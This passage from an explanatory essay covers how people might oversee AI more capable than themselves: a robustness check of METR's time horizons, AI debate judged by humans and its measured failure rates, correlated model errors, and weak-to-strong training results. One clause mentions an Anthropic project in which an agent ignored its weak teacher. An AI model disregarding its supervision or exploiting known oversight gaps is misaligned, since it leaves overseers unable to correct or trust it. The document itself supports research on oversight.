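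The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

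Some important work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

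### Two models argue

Experts can still recognise a bad evaluation design, but they may eventually have to judge work they do not understand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer to a question in front of a human judge. They hoped each would expose the other's mistakes, so the judge would have to settle only a small part of the dispute.

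Suppose two models give different totals for 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The judge asks each model for the totals of the first and second halves. If the overall totals differ, the totals for at least one half must differ too. The judge picks that half and divides it again. After ten rounds, the models' answers differ on a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge can therefore expose a false total without doing any of the addition.

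Most arguments do not divide so neatly. A model can give a long argument containing a mistake that its opponent cannot find, even when the opponent correctly identifies the conclusion as wrong. Researchers noticed this problem in early experiments with human debaters. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids it in theory, but only if small errors in judging individual steps do not greatly change the conclusion.

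The best early results came from cases where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate again helped when the judge lacked information. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information but less ability, which is closer to the position of a person judging work beyond their understanding.

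Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well oversight would work as the gap in ability between an AI and its overseer grew. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the points. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. Debate did better than the three other kinds of oversight they studied, none of which reached 14%, but it would still fail almost half the time, which makes it a poor safeguard.

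Debate also can expose a false claim only if one of the models disputes it, which is unlikely when both make the same error. Gorbett and colleagues did not test debates, but they note that debate, like other forms of oversight by AI, depends on the checker remaining useful when the other model is wrong. Their results suggest that developers should measure how often two models make the same errors before relying on a debate between them.

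### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach assumes that the supervisor will make mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from examples labeled by a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The stronger model may already have the knowledge it needs, in which case the labels only have to show it what the task is. If the weaker model's mistakes are random, the stronger model may learn the pattern behind the labels and do better than the weaker one, as Goldberg's formulas did better than the clinicians they imitated. But it may also learn the weaker model's mistakes if they are systematic.

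Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score).

The best score comes from training the strong model on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 78% and the best score is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the best score, or 60% of the gap.

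Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, using a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. On language tasks, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher but still short of its own ability. Simply training on the weak labels worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train models. Later work by Goel and colleagues, cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that the method works less well when the teacher and student give similar outputs.

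The Anthropic project in which an agent ignored the weak teacher also produced one of the best results so far. Human researchers spent seven days trying existing methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in another five days. The agents' best method recovered 94% on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on programming tasks. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's ordinary training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

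All these experiments used tasks with known answers, which the researchers hid from the student and later used to score it. When no person can produce the right answers, nobody can calculate the share of the gap recovered. Researchers can make the experiments more realistic by using harder tasks and teachers that make human-like mistakes, but they will still have to decide whether success on questions people can answer predicts success on questions people cannot answer.
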